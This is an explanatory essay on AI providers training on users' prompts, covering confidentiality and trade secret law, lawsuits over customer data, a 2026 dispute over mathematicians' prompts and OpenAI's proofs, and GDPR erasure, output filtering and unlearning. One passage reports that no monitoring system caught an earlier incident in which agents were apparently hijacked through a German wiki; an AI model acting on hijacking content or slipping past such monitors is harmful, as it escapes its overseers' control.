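A company can breach a confidence by profiting from a secret without telling anyone. If the clinic showed its formula to a supplier, and the supplier opened a rival clinic and used the formula to always charge slightly less, the clinic would suffer the harm it had tried to prevent, even though the supplier had told no one else. For this reason, the test in *Coco v Clark* refers to unauthorised use.

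The English Court of Appeal applied this principle to memory in *Seager v Copydex* (1967). An inventor had described an idea for a carpet grip to a company during negotiations over a different design. The negotiations failed, and the company later developed a grip much like his. The court accepted that the company's staff believed the idea was their own, but held the company liable because they had unconsciously used what he told them in confidence. A provider therefore can't defeat a claim simply by showing that it kept no document and didn't mean to copy.

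Commercial contracts often state the same rule expressly. Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allow the recipient to use confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. The recipient may therefore use the information to answer the manager's request, but not to train a general model for other customers unless another clause permits it. This restriction is the main reason premise 6 fails for business accounts, and it would apply even without a separate promise about training.

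OpenAI's consumer terms contain no confidentiality clause. A duty of confidence can arise without a contract, but a user who has accepted a licence to improve services will find it hard to argue that training was unauthorised. A user who has opted out has a better argument. The clinic also has a better argument if the manager pasted in the formula without its permission, because the clinic itself may never have accepted the terms. It would still have to show that the provider knew or ought to have known that the formula was confidential, which is difficult when software handles millions of prompts and nobody reads most of them. Written notice to the provider would strengthen the clinic's case over anything the provider does afterwards.

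### What trade secret law requires

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and the EU Trade Secrets Directive of the same year define a trade secret similarly, and Britain kept the directive's definition after leaving the EU. The information must not be generally known to people in the field or easy for them to obtain. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The requirement of commercial value, which doesn't apply to a duty of confidence, could matter in the mathematicians' dispute with OpenAI, since academic work doesn't always have a market.

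The clinic's formula probably has commercial value, since a rival that knew it could predict the clinic's quotations. But a rival could also work it out lawfully from the clinic's costs and prices. If a scan that costs the clinic 100 sells for 200, and one that costs 200 sells for 340, then:

(340 − 200) ÷ (200 − 100) = 1.4

and 200 − 1.4 × 100 = 60

Two examples reveal the whole formula. It is therefore secret only as long as rivals don't know the clinic's costs.

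The clinic would also have to show that someone wrongfully acquired, used or disclosed the formula. A provider that receives it in the manager's own prompt has usually not acquired it wrongfully, so the clinic would have to show wrongful use or disclosure. Premise 2 doesn't help the provider much here, because the American statute protects intangible information "whether or how stored", so the clinic doesn't have to prove that weights are a copy.

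Whether training counts as use is less certain. The provider could argue that the model would have learned just as much about tidying letters from a letter with an invented formula, and that nobody ever used the real one to set a price. The clinic could reply that the provider processed its secret to improve a commercial product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a summary of the law that US judges often consult, defines use broadly, as any exploitation likely to injure the owner or enrich the defendant. But one prompt among millions brings the provider almost no measurable gain, so the clinic's case would be much stronger if the model applied the formula for other customers.

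If the chatbot revealed the formula to a rival, the clinic might have a claim against the provider but not against the rival, who could have asked an ordinary question about pricing without knowing the answer was secret. If enough people received the same answer, the formula would no longer be secret. A court order that prevents disclosure is therefore more useful to the clinic than a right to sue afterwards.

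### Does pasting a secret into a chatbot weaken it?

A business can share a trade secret without losing legal protection for it. Companies routinely give secrets to accountants, suppliers and cloud services that agree to protect them. A business account with a confidentiality clause and a no-training promise is a similar arrangement.

A consumer account that permits training is riskier. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court stated that disclosing a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it ends the owner's property right. The case concerned pesticide data held by a federal agency. Monsanto could expect the agency to keep data secret if it had submitted them while the law promised confidentiality, but not if it submitted them after the law allowed the agency to use and disclose them. A provider could draw the same distinction between prompts sent under a no-training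 promise and prompts sent under terms that permit training. Google's warning to Gemini users not to enter confidential information would strengthen this argument.

However, accepting a provider's terms doesn't make the formula public. A competitor can't read the log, and the experiments on memorisation suggest that a model is unlikely to reproduce text from a single prompt. The law also requires only reasonable protection. The clinic shouldn't necessarily lose trade secret protection over one employee's mistake if it had banned consumer chatbots, trained its staff and paid for a business account. But if staff pasted the formula into personal accounts every week and the managers knew, the clinic would find it hard to show that it had protected the secret reasonably.

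Whether a trade secret claim survives may depend on the defendant. The clinic may be unable to sue the provider for training because it accepted the terms, but the formula may still be secret enough to support a claim against a former employee who takes it to a competitor. Pasting a secret into a consumer chatbot weakens the claim, most clearly against the provider, but doesn't automatically defeat it.

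### The employee who remembers

AI providers can argue that a model learns general skills from prompts, much as a consultant learns about pricing by working for 50 clinics. When a contract ends, she can't erase that experience, and the law lets her use it elsewhere. On this argument, deleting the prompts is like a consultant returning her clients' files.

The law on former employees gives this analogy some support. The EU directive protects workers' freedom to use experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of employment. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the English Court of Appeal allowed a former sales manager to use what he knew about his old employer's customers and prices, because this knowledge was not secret enough to be protected after he left. The same objection could apply to the clinic's simple formula.

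California also rejects the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", under which a court can restrict a former employee's new job because he would inevitably use what he knows. Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* discusses the doctrine in connection with a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets by hiring eight xAI employees, two of whom had allegedly taken source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to the departures but not to misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that she also dismissed xAI's amended complaint and warned that a contrary ruling could expose employers to liability whenever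 they asked candidates about past work.

These rules exist largely because people need to earn a living and can't choose what to forget. A provider, by contrast, can choose before training which prompts to use. It can also run the same weights on thousands of servers, so a secret the model has memorised can reach far more people than one consultant could tell. In *xAI*, any secrets that reached OpenAI would have come through the people it hired, whereas an AI provider receives a customer's formula directly from the customer, under a contract that may limit its use.

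Even for people, having only memorised a trade secret is not a general defence. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a client list could be a trade secret even though a former employee had taken it only in his memory. It is useful to distinguish a skill from a particular secret. A provider whose model has learned to write better letters resembles a consultant who has gained experience, while a provider whose model can recite or apply a clinic's secret formula resembles the employee who memorised the client list.

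Companies sometimes negotiate a residuals clause, which lets a recipient use what its staff remember of confidential information. A typical clause covers what people retain in their "unaided memory" and excludes anything they memorised deliberately for reuse. A provider would have trouble applying this wording to a model's weights, because they are a file of numbers rather than the unaided memory of a member of staff. An adapter built to recall the clinic's files would also come close to falling under the exclusion for deliberate memorisation.

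A provider could draft a new kind of residuals clause that expressly covers trained models. A customer who signed it would give up much of the protection in the rest of the contract. The confidentiality sections of Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement contain no residuals clause.

### Lawsuits over customers' private content

The closest case to the clinic's is *Khan v. Figma*. Figma makes design software, and its customers often upload unreleased work. Raza Khan, a startup founder, filed a proposed class action in California in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figma Trained AI on User Data Without Consent, Class Action Says* (2025) reported his allegation that Figma had trained AI models on customers' designs after promising for years not to use their data for its own purposes. According to Holland & Knight (2026), he also alleged that Figma changed its terms and then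 opted customers into "Content Training" by default. The suit also accuses Figma of misappropriating customers' trade secrets, according to CryptoRank's *Figma hit with class action*.

LexisNexis' *Figma sued for allegedly misusing customer data for AI training* reports that Figma denied training on customer data without explicit authorisation. Figma also said that its training focuses on "general patterns rather than specific content", which is the claim in premise 6. If Figma had promised not to train on customers' content at all, learning only patterns from it would be no defence. No court has ruled on that point. Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026) reports that Judge Charles Breyer sent the dispute to arbitration in May 2026 because Khan had accepted terms that required it.

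*Pierce v. Photobucket* concerns new terms applied to old content. Photobucket is a photo-hosting site that had more than 13 billion images at its peak. According to Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*, the plaintiffs allege that it planned to license its archive for AI training and facial recognition. In 2024 it emailed former users and treated anyone who didn't opt out within 45 days as having agreed to the use of their biometric data. Photobucket claims that it never carried out the plan.

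On 10 March 2026 the court ruled differently for different plaintiffs. *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that two former users had not accepted the new terms merely by leaving their photos on the site. A third had accepted them because her 2006 terms advised her to check for updates, although she had last logged in no later than 2011. Goldman finds this distinction unpersuasive. The court held that the arbitration clause didn't bind the fourth plaintiff, who never had an account and appeared only in photos that someone else had uploaded. This suggests that an arbitration clause in the manager's terms wouldn't bind a person in Mr Hale's position.

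The plaintiffs can seek only court orders, not damages, and their case is on hold until the third user's arbitration ends. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In complex decision, Judge Brimmer administratively closes lawsuit v. Photobucket* (2026) notes that any party can ask to reopen the case for good cause. The ruling is a warning to providers that want to train on old prompts under new terms. Anthropic's commercial terms avoid part of the problem by stating that changes don't apply retroactively.

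Other plaintiffs have struggled to show that a company used their data. In January 2025, a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had broken a promise by sharing Premium users' private messages to train AI. He withdrew the suit nine days later, after LinkedIn said it had no merit (Insurance Journal, 2025). In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs objected that Google had switched on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2026 that they lacked standing because they described what Gemini could do with their messages but not what it had done, as the litigation lawyer Wen explains.

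Claims about recorded conversations have gone further. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer who phoned Domino's to order a pizza alleged that ConverseNow, an AI company, had secretly recorded her name, address and card details and used such recordings to improve its service. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that the court let her wiretapping claims proceed. The court considered what ConverseNow was capable of doing with the calls when deciding whether it was a third party to them. This is consistent with *Thele* because Taylor also alleged that ConverseNow had actually recorded her call. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that in August 2026 another judge let the main privacy claims against Otter.ai, a transcription company, proceed over the recording, transcription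 and retention of private conversations.

A clinic suing over training would have the same problem proving its case as the plaintiffs in *Thele*, since only the provider knows which prompts it used. The clinic could plant a false formula in its prompts and later ask the chatbot for it. If the chatbot reproduced the formula, that would be strong evidence of training. But the Hubble experiments found almost no trace of text that appeared only once, so a failure to reproduce it would not show that the provider had kept its promise not to train on the prompts. To find out, the clinic would need to get the provider's training records through an audit clause or a court order.

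## The 2026 dispute over mathematicians' prompts

In the summer of 2026, several mathematicians faced the same problem of proof as the clinic. They had worked on unpublished ideas with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then announced results close to those ideas. Only OpenAI had the records that could show whether its results were connected to the mathematicians' work.

Their complaints raise separate questions about access, training and influence. Access means that a person or an AI agent looked at the prompts, and training means that OpenAI used them to adjust a model's weights. Influence means that without this training, the model would have failed, taken longer or found a different proof. A training program can process millions of chats that nobody reads, and a model trained on someone's drafts might have found the same proof without them.

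### A year of drafts and 88 hours of computing

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can blow up, meaning that its speeds grow without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year on related problems. They built on forcing, a method Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed to look for blow-ups in fluids pushed by an external force. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the pair extensively used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. Scientific American reports that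 progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with a force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents, working together for about 50 hours, found a blow-up for the Euler equations without a force. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 proved that a fluid under a smooth force can blow up, which resolves the prize problem. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

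OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge on 6 September. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying OpenAI replied that the model "did not look up user data". He asked again about training and says he got no answer. He and Alpöge published their results on 7 September, and OpenAI published its proof the next day.

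The two sides also disagree about offers of authorship and about a remark on Buckmaster's career, for which OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck has apologised. Neither disagreement is relevant to what happened to the prompts.

### OpenAI's statements compared

OpenAI and Bubeck commented on the prompts on 8 September. On the evening of 9 September, OpenAI gave the New York Times a stronger statement, which Smithsonian Magazine quotes.

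| Date and speaker | Words | What they cover | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 September, OpenAI | Researchers and agents "did not see any of their work through any means" before publication | Access | Training that nobody watched |
| 8 September, OpenAI | "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem" | Access for this purpose | Access for other purposes, such as preparing training data |
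| 8 September, OpenAI | "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, though this is "unlikely" | Training | Whether it happened, and whether it affected the proof |
| 8 September, Bubeck | "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models" | What staff gave the agents | Training |
| 9 September, OpenAI | "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, "including training" | Training and influence | Earlier prompts, Alpöge's prompts and other OpenAI products |

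Bubeck's words come from a press briefing reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

The statements of 8 and 9 September can both be true, although they sound contradictory. For example, if the newest user data in OpenAI's training sets dated from early July, the company could be certain about later prompts and uncertain about earlier ones. The phrase "in any way" is also broad enough to cover indirect routes, such as training an older model on the prompts and then using its answers to train the new one.

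The categorical denial reaches back two months from 9 September, to 9 July, so it covers the breakthrough of 15 August and the drafts that followed. Prompts about these were the most likely to have revealed a proof. The denial doesn't cover roughly the first ten months of the project, when prompts would have contained preliminary results, failed attempts and the decision to pursue forcing. Those earlier prompts were probably less valuable, although knowing which approaches fail can save another team a lot of work.

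In the admission of 8 September, "data derived from their usage" could include ratings, reward signals or exercises that a model wrote from a chat, as well as edited chats. Willison complains that AI companies don't explain what they mean by using data to improve their models. He asks how likely it is that someone's partial solution to a Millennium problem, worked out in ChatGPT, would help a later model solve it for somebody else first.

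OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on secured computers without live web access. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports his remarks and adds that no monitoring system had caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents this time, but outsiders would need the agents' logs to check that.

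A week later Cox revealed Project Lily, in which contractors read ChatGPT conversations to rate the answers. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Project Lily* that they sometimes read whole conversations, and that one aim was to make the model flatter users less. These reports don't connect the project to the mathematicians. But reviewers don't see usernames, so one could read a mathematician's chat without knowing whose it was. To be sure that no reviewer had read a particular chat, OpenAI would need records of which chats it sent them.

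### Whether the drafts shaped the proof

There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the pair's data. Buckmaster says that he doesn't know whether it did and that he isn't accusing anyone. OpenAI says that the proofs "differ significantly" and that even the Euler results are different, because the pair's result involves a force acting on the fluid and OpenAI's does not.

The main reason for suspicion is a similarity in method. OpenAI's agents and the pair both used the force, which most mathematicians left out because they expected it to make no difference. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem followed a method similar to the pair's, but its Euler proof did not.

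Published work can explain this similarity. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The official problem has four versions, two of which would count as a disproof. OpenAI also assigned those two to separate groups of agents, so some agents worked on the version with a force from the start.

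The number of agents matters as well. Suppose that an agent working alone would try forcing only once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents tries it is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

In a search this large, OpenAI's agents would probably try an unpopular approach without help from private prompts. However, the agents shared ideas, so their attempts were not independent, and trying a method is much easier than making it work.

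The pair's work did affect OpenAI's project in another way. OpenAI says it started the project because of a rumour that it later realised was about the pair. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for people to set agents looking for it. A company can learn from a rumour that a problem is worth millions of dollars of computing, even if it never trains on a draft.

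The experiments on memorisation suggest that training on the drafts could have left a trace in the model. A text that appears once has little effect, but a year of revised drafts repeats the same definitions and arguments many times, as the clinic's quotations repeat its formula. However, the experiments tested whether models could recall names, numbers and passages, not how much a set of drafts improves a model's ability to prove a theorem. OpenAI's general assurance that its models don't keep copies of training data doesn't answer Buckmaster's question either, since a model can learn a technique without keeping the text it learned from.

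### Andreas Thom's question about ChatGPT

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had settled ten open problems. One of the results was an example of a non-sofic group; mathematicians had not known whether any existed. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and reversed, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate every finite part of it as closely as one likes.

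Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, had published an approach to this problem with Gábor Kun. He and a Dresden colleague had spent months discussing extensions of it with ChatGPT. Shortly after the announcement, he wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, he asked whether those conversations were "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". Sellke replied: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

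Read literally, the reply denies both training and access. Thom objected to the breadth of the answer and the lack of evidence for it, especially after OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out training in Buckmaster's case. He now thinks that Sellke addressed only access, and calls the reply "plainly dishonest". It could also have been a careless answer to half of his question, or OpenAI might have checked his account and found nothing, and we can't tell from the reply which explanation is right.

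Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom switched off training on 29 June, about a month before the announcement. The setting doesn't apply to earlier conversations, so OpenAI may have been free to train on his chats from the months before. Thom was surprised that Astra used the same approach as he and Kun had, because most researchers preferred methods based on quantum games. But he has not claimed to have proof that OpenAI used his chats, and the model could have learned the approach from his published papers.

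Another of the August results was about packing balls in high-dimensional spaces. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American that OpenAI's paper on it presented as its own an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written. If he is right, a missing citation is not evidence that a model drew on private prompts, because a model can also fail to credit published work.

OpenAI had not responded publicly to Thom by 10 September, according to Notebookcheck. No independent audit of his complaint or Buckmaster's is public. Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI has released 722 research papers with AI-created solutions to problems across mathematics. With so many results, other users have very likely discussed some of the same problems with ChatGPT, so overlap alone is weak evidence that a user's chats contributed to a solution.

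### Personal data, permission and credit

A proof idea is not in itself personal data, because it is about mathematics and not a person. A log of Thom's chats is personal data as long as it is tied to his account. This probably includes the mathematics he typed, by the reasoning in *Nowak*, where the court held that a candidate's exam answers were his personal data.

Removing his account details might not make the chats anonymous, because so few people work on some problems that a specialist could recognise the author. Thom's own objection is that de-identification "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea". He is right, since a model might learn how to approach the problem even from a draft that nobody could trace to him. Data-protection law can't help him with that.

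Thom can probably use the GDPR because he lives and works in the EU. He could formally request a copy of his data and ask what OpenAI used it for and who received it. OpenAI would normally have a month to answer. An incomplete or false answer could lead to a complaint to a data-protection authority, whereas one given in an email between researchers would not. But if OpenAI had already separated the chats from his account, it might reply that it could no longer find them. Buckmaster, in New York, would generally have to rely on his contract and American law.

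His contractual position depends on his account type. According to its help page, OpenAI may train on content from services for individuals "such as ChatGPT and Codex" unless the user opts out. The heading for these services in the 13 March 2026 version instead named ChatGPT, Sora and Operator. Both lists are examples, so the March heading didn't exclude Codex, but a Codex user could easily have missed that it applied to them.

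Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* notes that it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex as a consumer or under an enterprise agreement. He says he paid OpenAI a large bill from his research funds, but a researcher can buy either kind of account with such funds.

If he had an individual account with training switched on, OpenAI had permission to train on his drafts. A claim for trade secret misappropriation or breach of confidence would then be difficult, and copyright would protect the wording of the drafts but not the method. If he had switched training off and OpenAI trained on his later drafts anyway, it broke its promise, and the FTC could treat that as deceptive.

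OpenAI's business terms forbid it from using customer content "to develop or improve the Services" without explicit agreement. On 8 September the company said it could not rule out that data derived from the pair's usage had "helped improve our models". If the pair had used a business account and never agreed to this, OpenAI would have been admitting a possible breach of contract. It could argue that de-identified data derived from a draft are no longer customer content, but a judge might not accept that if the data still contained the pair's argument.

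None of these claims would give a mathematician credit for a proof. OpenAI has recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force, and says it doesn't plan to claim the Millennium Prize. Other mathematicians and journals should judge whether the pair or Thom deserve more credit, and they can take an unpublished contribution seriously even if OpenAI had a legal right to train on it.

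### Records that could answer each question

OpenAI could address the question of access by releasing its records of which staff, contractors and agents opened the relevant chats. It says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts its team had used. The prompts would show what the team told the agents, but not what the model had already learned.

To find out whether it trained on the mathematicians' prompts, OpenAI could first check the account type and privacy settings on each date, then check which datasets it used for each version of the model. If the datasets lack account names, the mathematicians could supply unusual formulas and sentences from their drafts, and OpenAI could search the training text for them. This would find copied passages but might miss paraphrases and exercises based on a chat.

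The public records are far too general to show whether one person's chats were in the training data. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes datasets of trillions of tokens, some of which may include personal information. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics site, urges mathematicians to demand the training data, agents, prompts and dates behind the Navier–Stokes proof. An independent auditor could examine the most sensitive of these without publishing other users' chats.

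Influence is the hardest to establish. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and these might show when they first turned to forcing and which papers they had read. But a model can use an idea without recording where it learned it. A better test would be to train the same model without the drafts and run the search again, much like the EDPB's comparison of a model with and without one person's data. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the original search alone cost millions of dollars. The search would also have to be repeated more than once, because the agents' choices are partly random and a single repeat could fail by chance.

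All these checks are easier while the original chats still exist. If Thom asked OpenAI to erase his conversations now, he could destroy the text that an auditor would need to search for in the training data.

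## Deleting what a model has learned from users

OpenAI and Anthropic delete most chats within 30 days of a user's request, but this doesn't change a model they have already trained. If the model's weights contain Mr Hale's diagnosis and count as personal data, the GDPR gives him rights over the weights as well as the chat log. He can ask what data the provider has, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. A provider can do all this fairly easily with a file that has his name on it, but even finding his data in the weights is difficult.

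### Finding one patient in the weights

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Mr Hale can ask a controller whether it processes data about him. If it does, he can get a copy of the data and learn why the controller uses it, who receives it and how long the controller will keep it.

The provider would search the log first. If it has separated the chats from user accounts, it may not be able to tell one Hale from another. Article 11 lets a controller decline a request in that situation, unless the person supplies details that identify the right data. Mr Hale could give the name of his clinic and the date of his letter. According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, a developer that can't identify people doesn't have to keep its training data just to answer future requests. A duty to keep that data would make companies store more personal information. But once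 the log is deleted, the provider can search only the weights.

According to Hunton's *CNIL publishes recommendations on AI and GDPR*, the French regulator applies people's rights to models as well as to training datasets, unless the model is anonymous. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that the regulator expects developers of generative AI to have procedures for querying a model with prepared lists of questions, to check what it may have memorised. Nolte and colleagues suggest that people could also propose their own prompts. The provider would repeat each prompt under different settings, and would have to warn the person that the model may have invented some answers and that nobody can extract everything it contains.

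Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, developed a more systematic test. It compares a true statement about someone with false alternatives, and corrects for how common each answer is. In simplified form, the score for one illness is:

score = log (probability with Mr Hale's name ÷ probability with "this person") − α × (the same logarithm, averaged over similar names)

The number α sets the strength of the second correction. Suppose a model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.05 after Mr Hale's name, 0.04 after "this person" and 0.05 after similar names. For "sarcoidosis", the same three probabilities are 0.02, 0.001 and 0.002. With α = 1, asthma scores zero and sarcoidosis scores about 2.3, so sarcoidosis has the stronger link to Mr Hale even though asthma is the more likely answer.

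Staufer tested what 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, had memorised about 200 people. Memorisation increased with the size of the model and the person's presence on the web. Most patients have little web presence, so the test would probably find nothing about them unless a provider had trained on their details repeatedly.

The provider also needs to know the true answer to run the test. Mr Hale would have to tell the provider that he has sarcoidosis in order to find out whether its model contains that fact. The provider would then have a new record of his diagnosis, so many people would reasonably prefer not to ask.

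Even if a chatbot reveals the diagnosis, the source could be a web search or a database attached to the model. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* points out that Mr Hale would then have to send his request to whoever added that component, which may be a different company.

### Correcting a wrong answer

Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. CPO Magazine reports that the privacy group noyb relied on it in a complaint about ChatGPT, which had given several wrong dates for Max Schrems's birthday without indicating that it had no clear source. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce noted that OpenAI suggests users ask for erasure when the system is too complex for correction to be feasible, according to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

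Stopping a chatbot from repeating a false claim may be a good substitute for correcting it when the claim is about a private person's health. If a chatbot wrongly tells people that Mr Hale has tuberculosis, he probably doesn't want it to tell them about his sarcoidosis instead. A politician whom a chatbot wrongly describes as a convicted criminal has more reason to insist on a correction, because people may remain suspicious if the chatbot only stops repeating the claim.

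A provider can correct a log or a written memory by changing the text. It could also give the model a correct note to read before answering, but would then have to store Mr Hale's diagnosis as text. Editing the weights directly is less reliable. When Nolte and colleagues changed the US president's name in a small model, the model still gave the old name when the question was reworded.

### What the provider can erase

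Mr Hale can use the right to erasure in Article 17 if the provider no longer needs the data, if he objects and the provider has no overriding reason to continue, or if the processing was unlawful. Unlawfulness is probably his best ground, because none of the exceptions for health data clearly allows a provider to train a general chatbot on his diagnosis. If the clinic used a business account, he would normally send the request to the clinic, which would instruct the provider.

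| Measure | What it changes | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the log | The stored text | Anything the model has already learned |
| Delete an adapter | One customer's separate weights | The log, and shared weights trained on the same prompts |
| Block an output | The chatbot's answers | The content in the weights |
| Apply unlearning | Some or all of the model's weights | Traces that later tests may find |
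| Retrain without the data | The whole model | Older copies of the model |

Deleting the log is worthwhile even after a model has learned from it, because the provider might otherwise train its next model on the same letter. To prevent that, the provider also has to delete any copies in its training datasets.

An adapter is almost as easy to delete as a log. The clinic would lose everything else the adapter contained, but the provider could build a new one from the remaining letters in under a second with a method such as Doc-to-LoRA. Deletion is harder if engineers have added the adapter's values, BA, to the shared matrix W and overwritten W with the sum. They can subtract BA if they still have the adapter. Otherwise, they need an earlier copy of W.

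Retraining the shared model without Mr Hale's letter is the surest way to remove its influence. Nolte and colleagues note that the energy for retraining alone can cost several million dollars. The CNIL therefore allows developers to retrain periodically and deal with many requests at once, as PPC Land reports. Developers have to give users the updated version, and can require them by contract to use only regularly updated versions. That would not help much if thousands of strangers had already downloaded the old version.

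### Does blocking an answer count as erasure?

A provider can block Mr Hale's diagnosis by rejecting questions about his health, training the model to refuse them, or removing the diagnosis from answers before the user sees them. Filtering questions or answers leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training the model to refuse changes the weights, but can still leave the information in the model.

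As a result, the diagnosis may reappear when someone words the question differently, gets round the filter or runs a stolen copy of the model without it. A rule that blocks "Hale" near "sarcoidosis" would miss an answer about the lung disease of Northgate's bandleader. A broader rule might block harmless answers about other people named Hale. PPC Land reports that the CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to simple blacklists. A blacklist also requires the provider to keep a list of the people who asked to be forgotten.

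One argument for accepting a filter is that retraining can be disproportionate. PPC Land reports that the CNIL requires robust filters or similar measures in those cases. Nolte and colleagues, who consider most language models personal data, also think some providers may be able to filter outputs instead of removing data from the model. If nobody can get the diagnosis from the chatbot, Mr Hale has most of the practical protection he wanted.

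Search engines offer a precedent. Since a 2014 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, people can make Google remove certain links from the results of searches for their names, while the pages stay online. Staufer points out, however, that a search engine refers to documents elsewhere and can delete the entry in its own index. An AI provider that only blocked its model from outputting the information would still have that information inside the model.

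The wording of the GDPR also favours a stricter view. Storage counts as processing even when nobody sees the data, and Article 17 requires erasure. Article 18 separately covers *restriction*, where a controller keeps data but stops using them for most purposes. A diagnosis that a model is blocked from revealing looks more like restricted data than erased data, but it doesn't fully fit restriction either, because the provider still runs the weights that contain it.

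A filter is therefore a sensible first response to Mr Hale's request, and providers can reasonably argue from the CNIL's approach that a filter is sometimes enough. But this is one regulator's guidance, and a court could require more, particularly if the provider could retrain the model at its next regular update. A filter is a much weaker answer for an adapter, which the provider can simply delete.

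### How unlearning works

Unlearning means trying to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without fully retraining it. The goal is to end up with the model the provider would have had if it had never trained on Mr Hale's letter.

The most direct method reverses training by moving the weights to increase the loss on a text. Applied to the letter alone, this could damage the model's general knowledge of sarcoidosis or its ability to write letters, so engineers usually include other texts that the model should still handle well. Training then minimises:

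loss on texts to keep − λ × loss on texts to forget

A larger λ makes the model forget more aggressively and increases the risk to everything else it has learned. Too much forgetting can also hint at what was deleted. If the model gives every lung disease an ordinary probability for Mr Hale except sarcoidosis, which it practically never mentions, someone who compares the probabilities might guess why.

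Staufer describes several alternatives. In distillation, a new model learns from the old one's behaviour on examples that exclude the unwanted data. Local editing looks for the parts of the network that produce a particular fact, then changes or disables them. Another approach inserts small modules into the model, trains them to absorb the unwanted knowledge, then removes them.

A provider can also prepare for deletion before training by dividing the data into separate parts, training a model on each, and combining the models' answers. If it uses 100 equal parts and Mr Hale's letter is in one, it has to repeat only about 1% of the training to delete the letter. This removes the letter's influence completely, but a provider can't apply this method to a single large model that has already learned from all the data. Nolte and colleagues similarly think that unlearning in general would require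 companies to redesign how they build models.

All these methods require the provider to know what to remove. If it still has the original letter, it can use the exact text. If it has deleted the log, it has to work from whatever Mr Hale can tell it, and may miss other details from the same prompt.

### Tests of whether removed content comes back

A model may stop giving an answer while the information stays in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for this. After unlearning, they retrained the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then asked it about other removed facts that nobody could work out from the first group. The model recovered 88% of its pre-unlearning accuracy. Since the retraining didn't include those other facts, most of the information must still have been in the weights.

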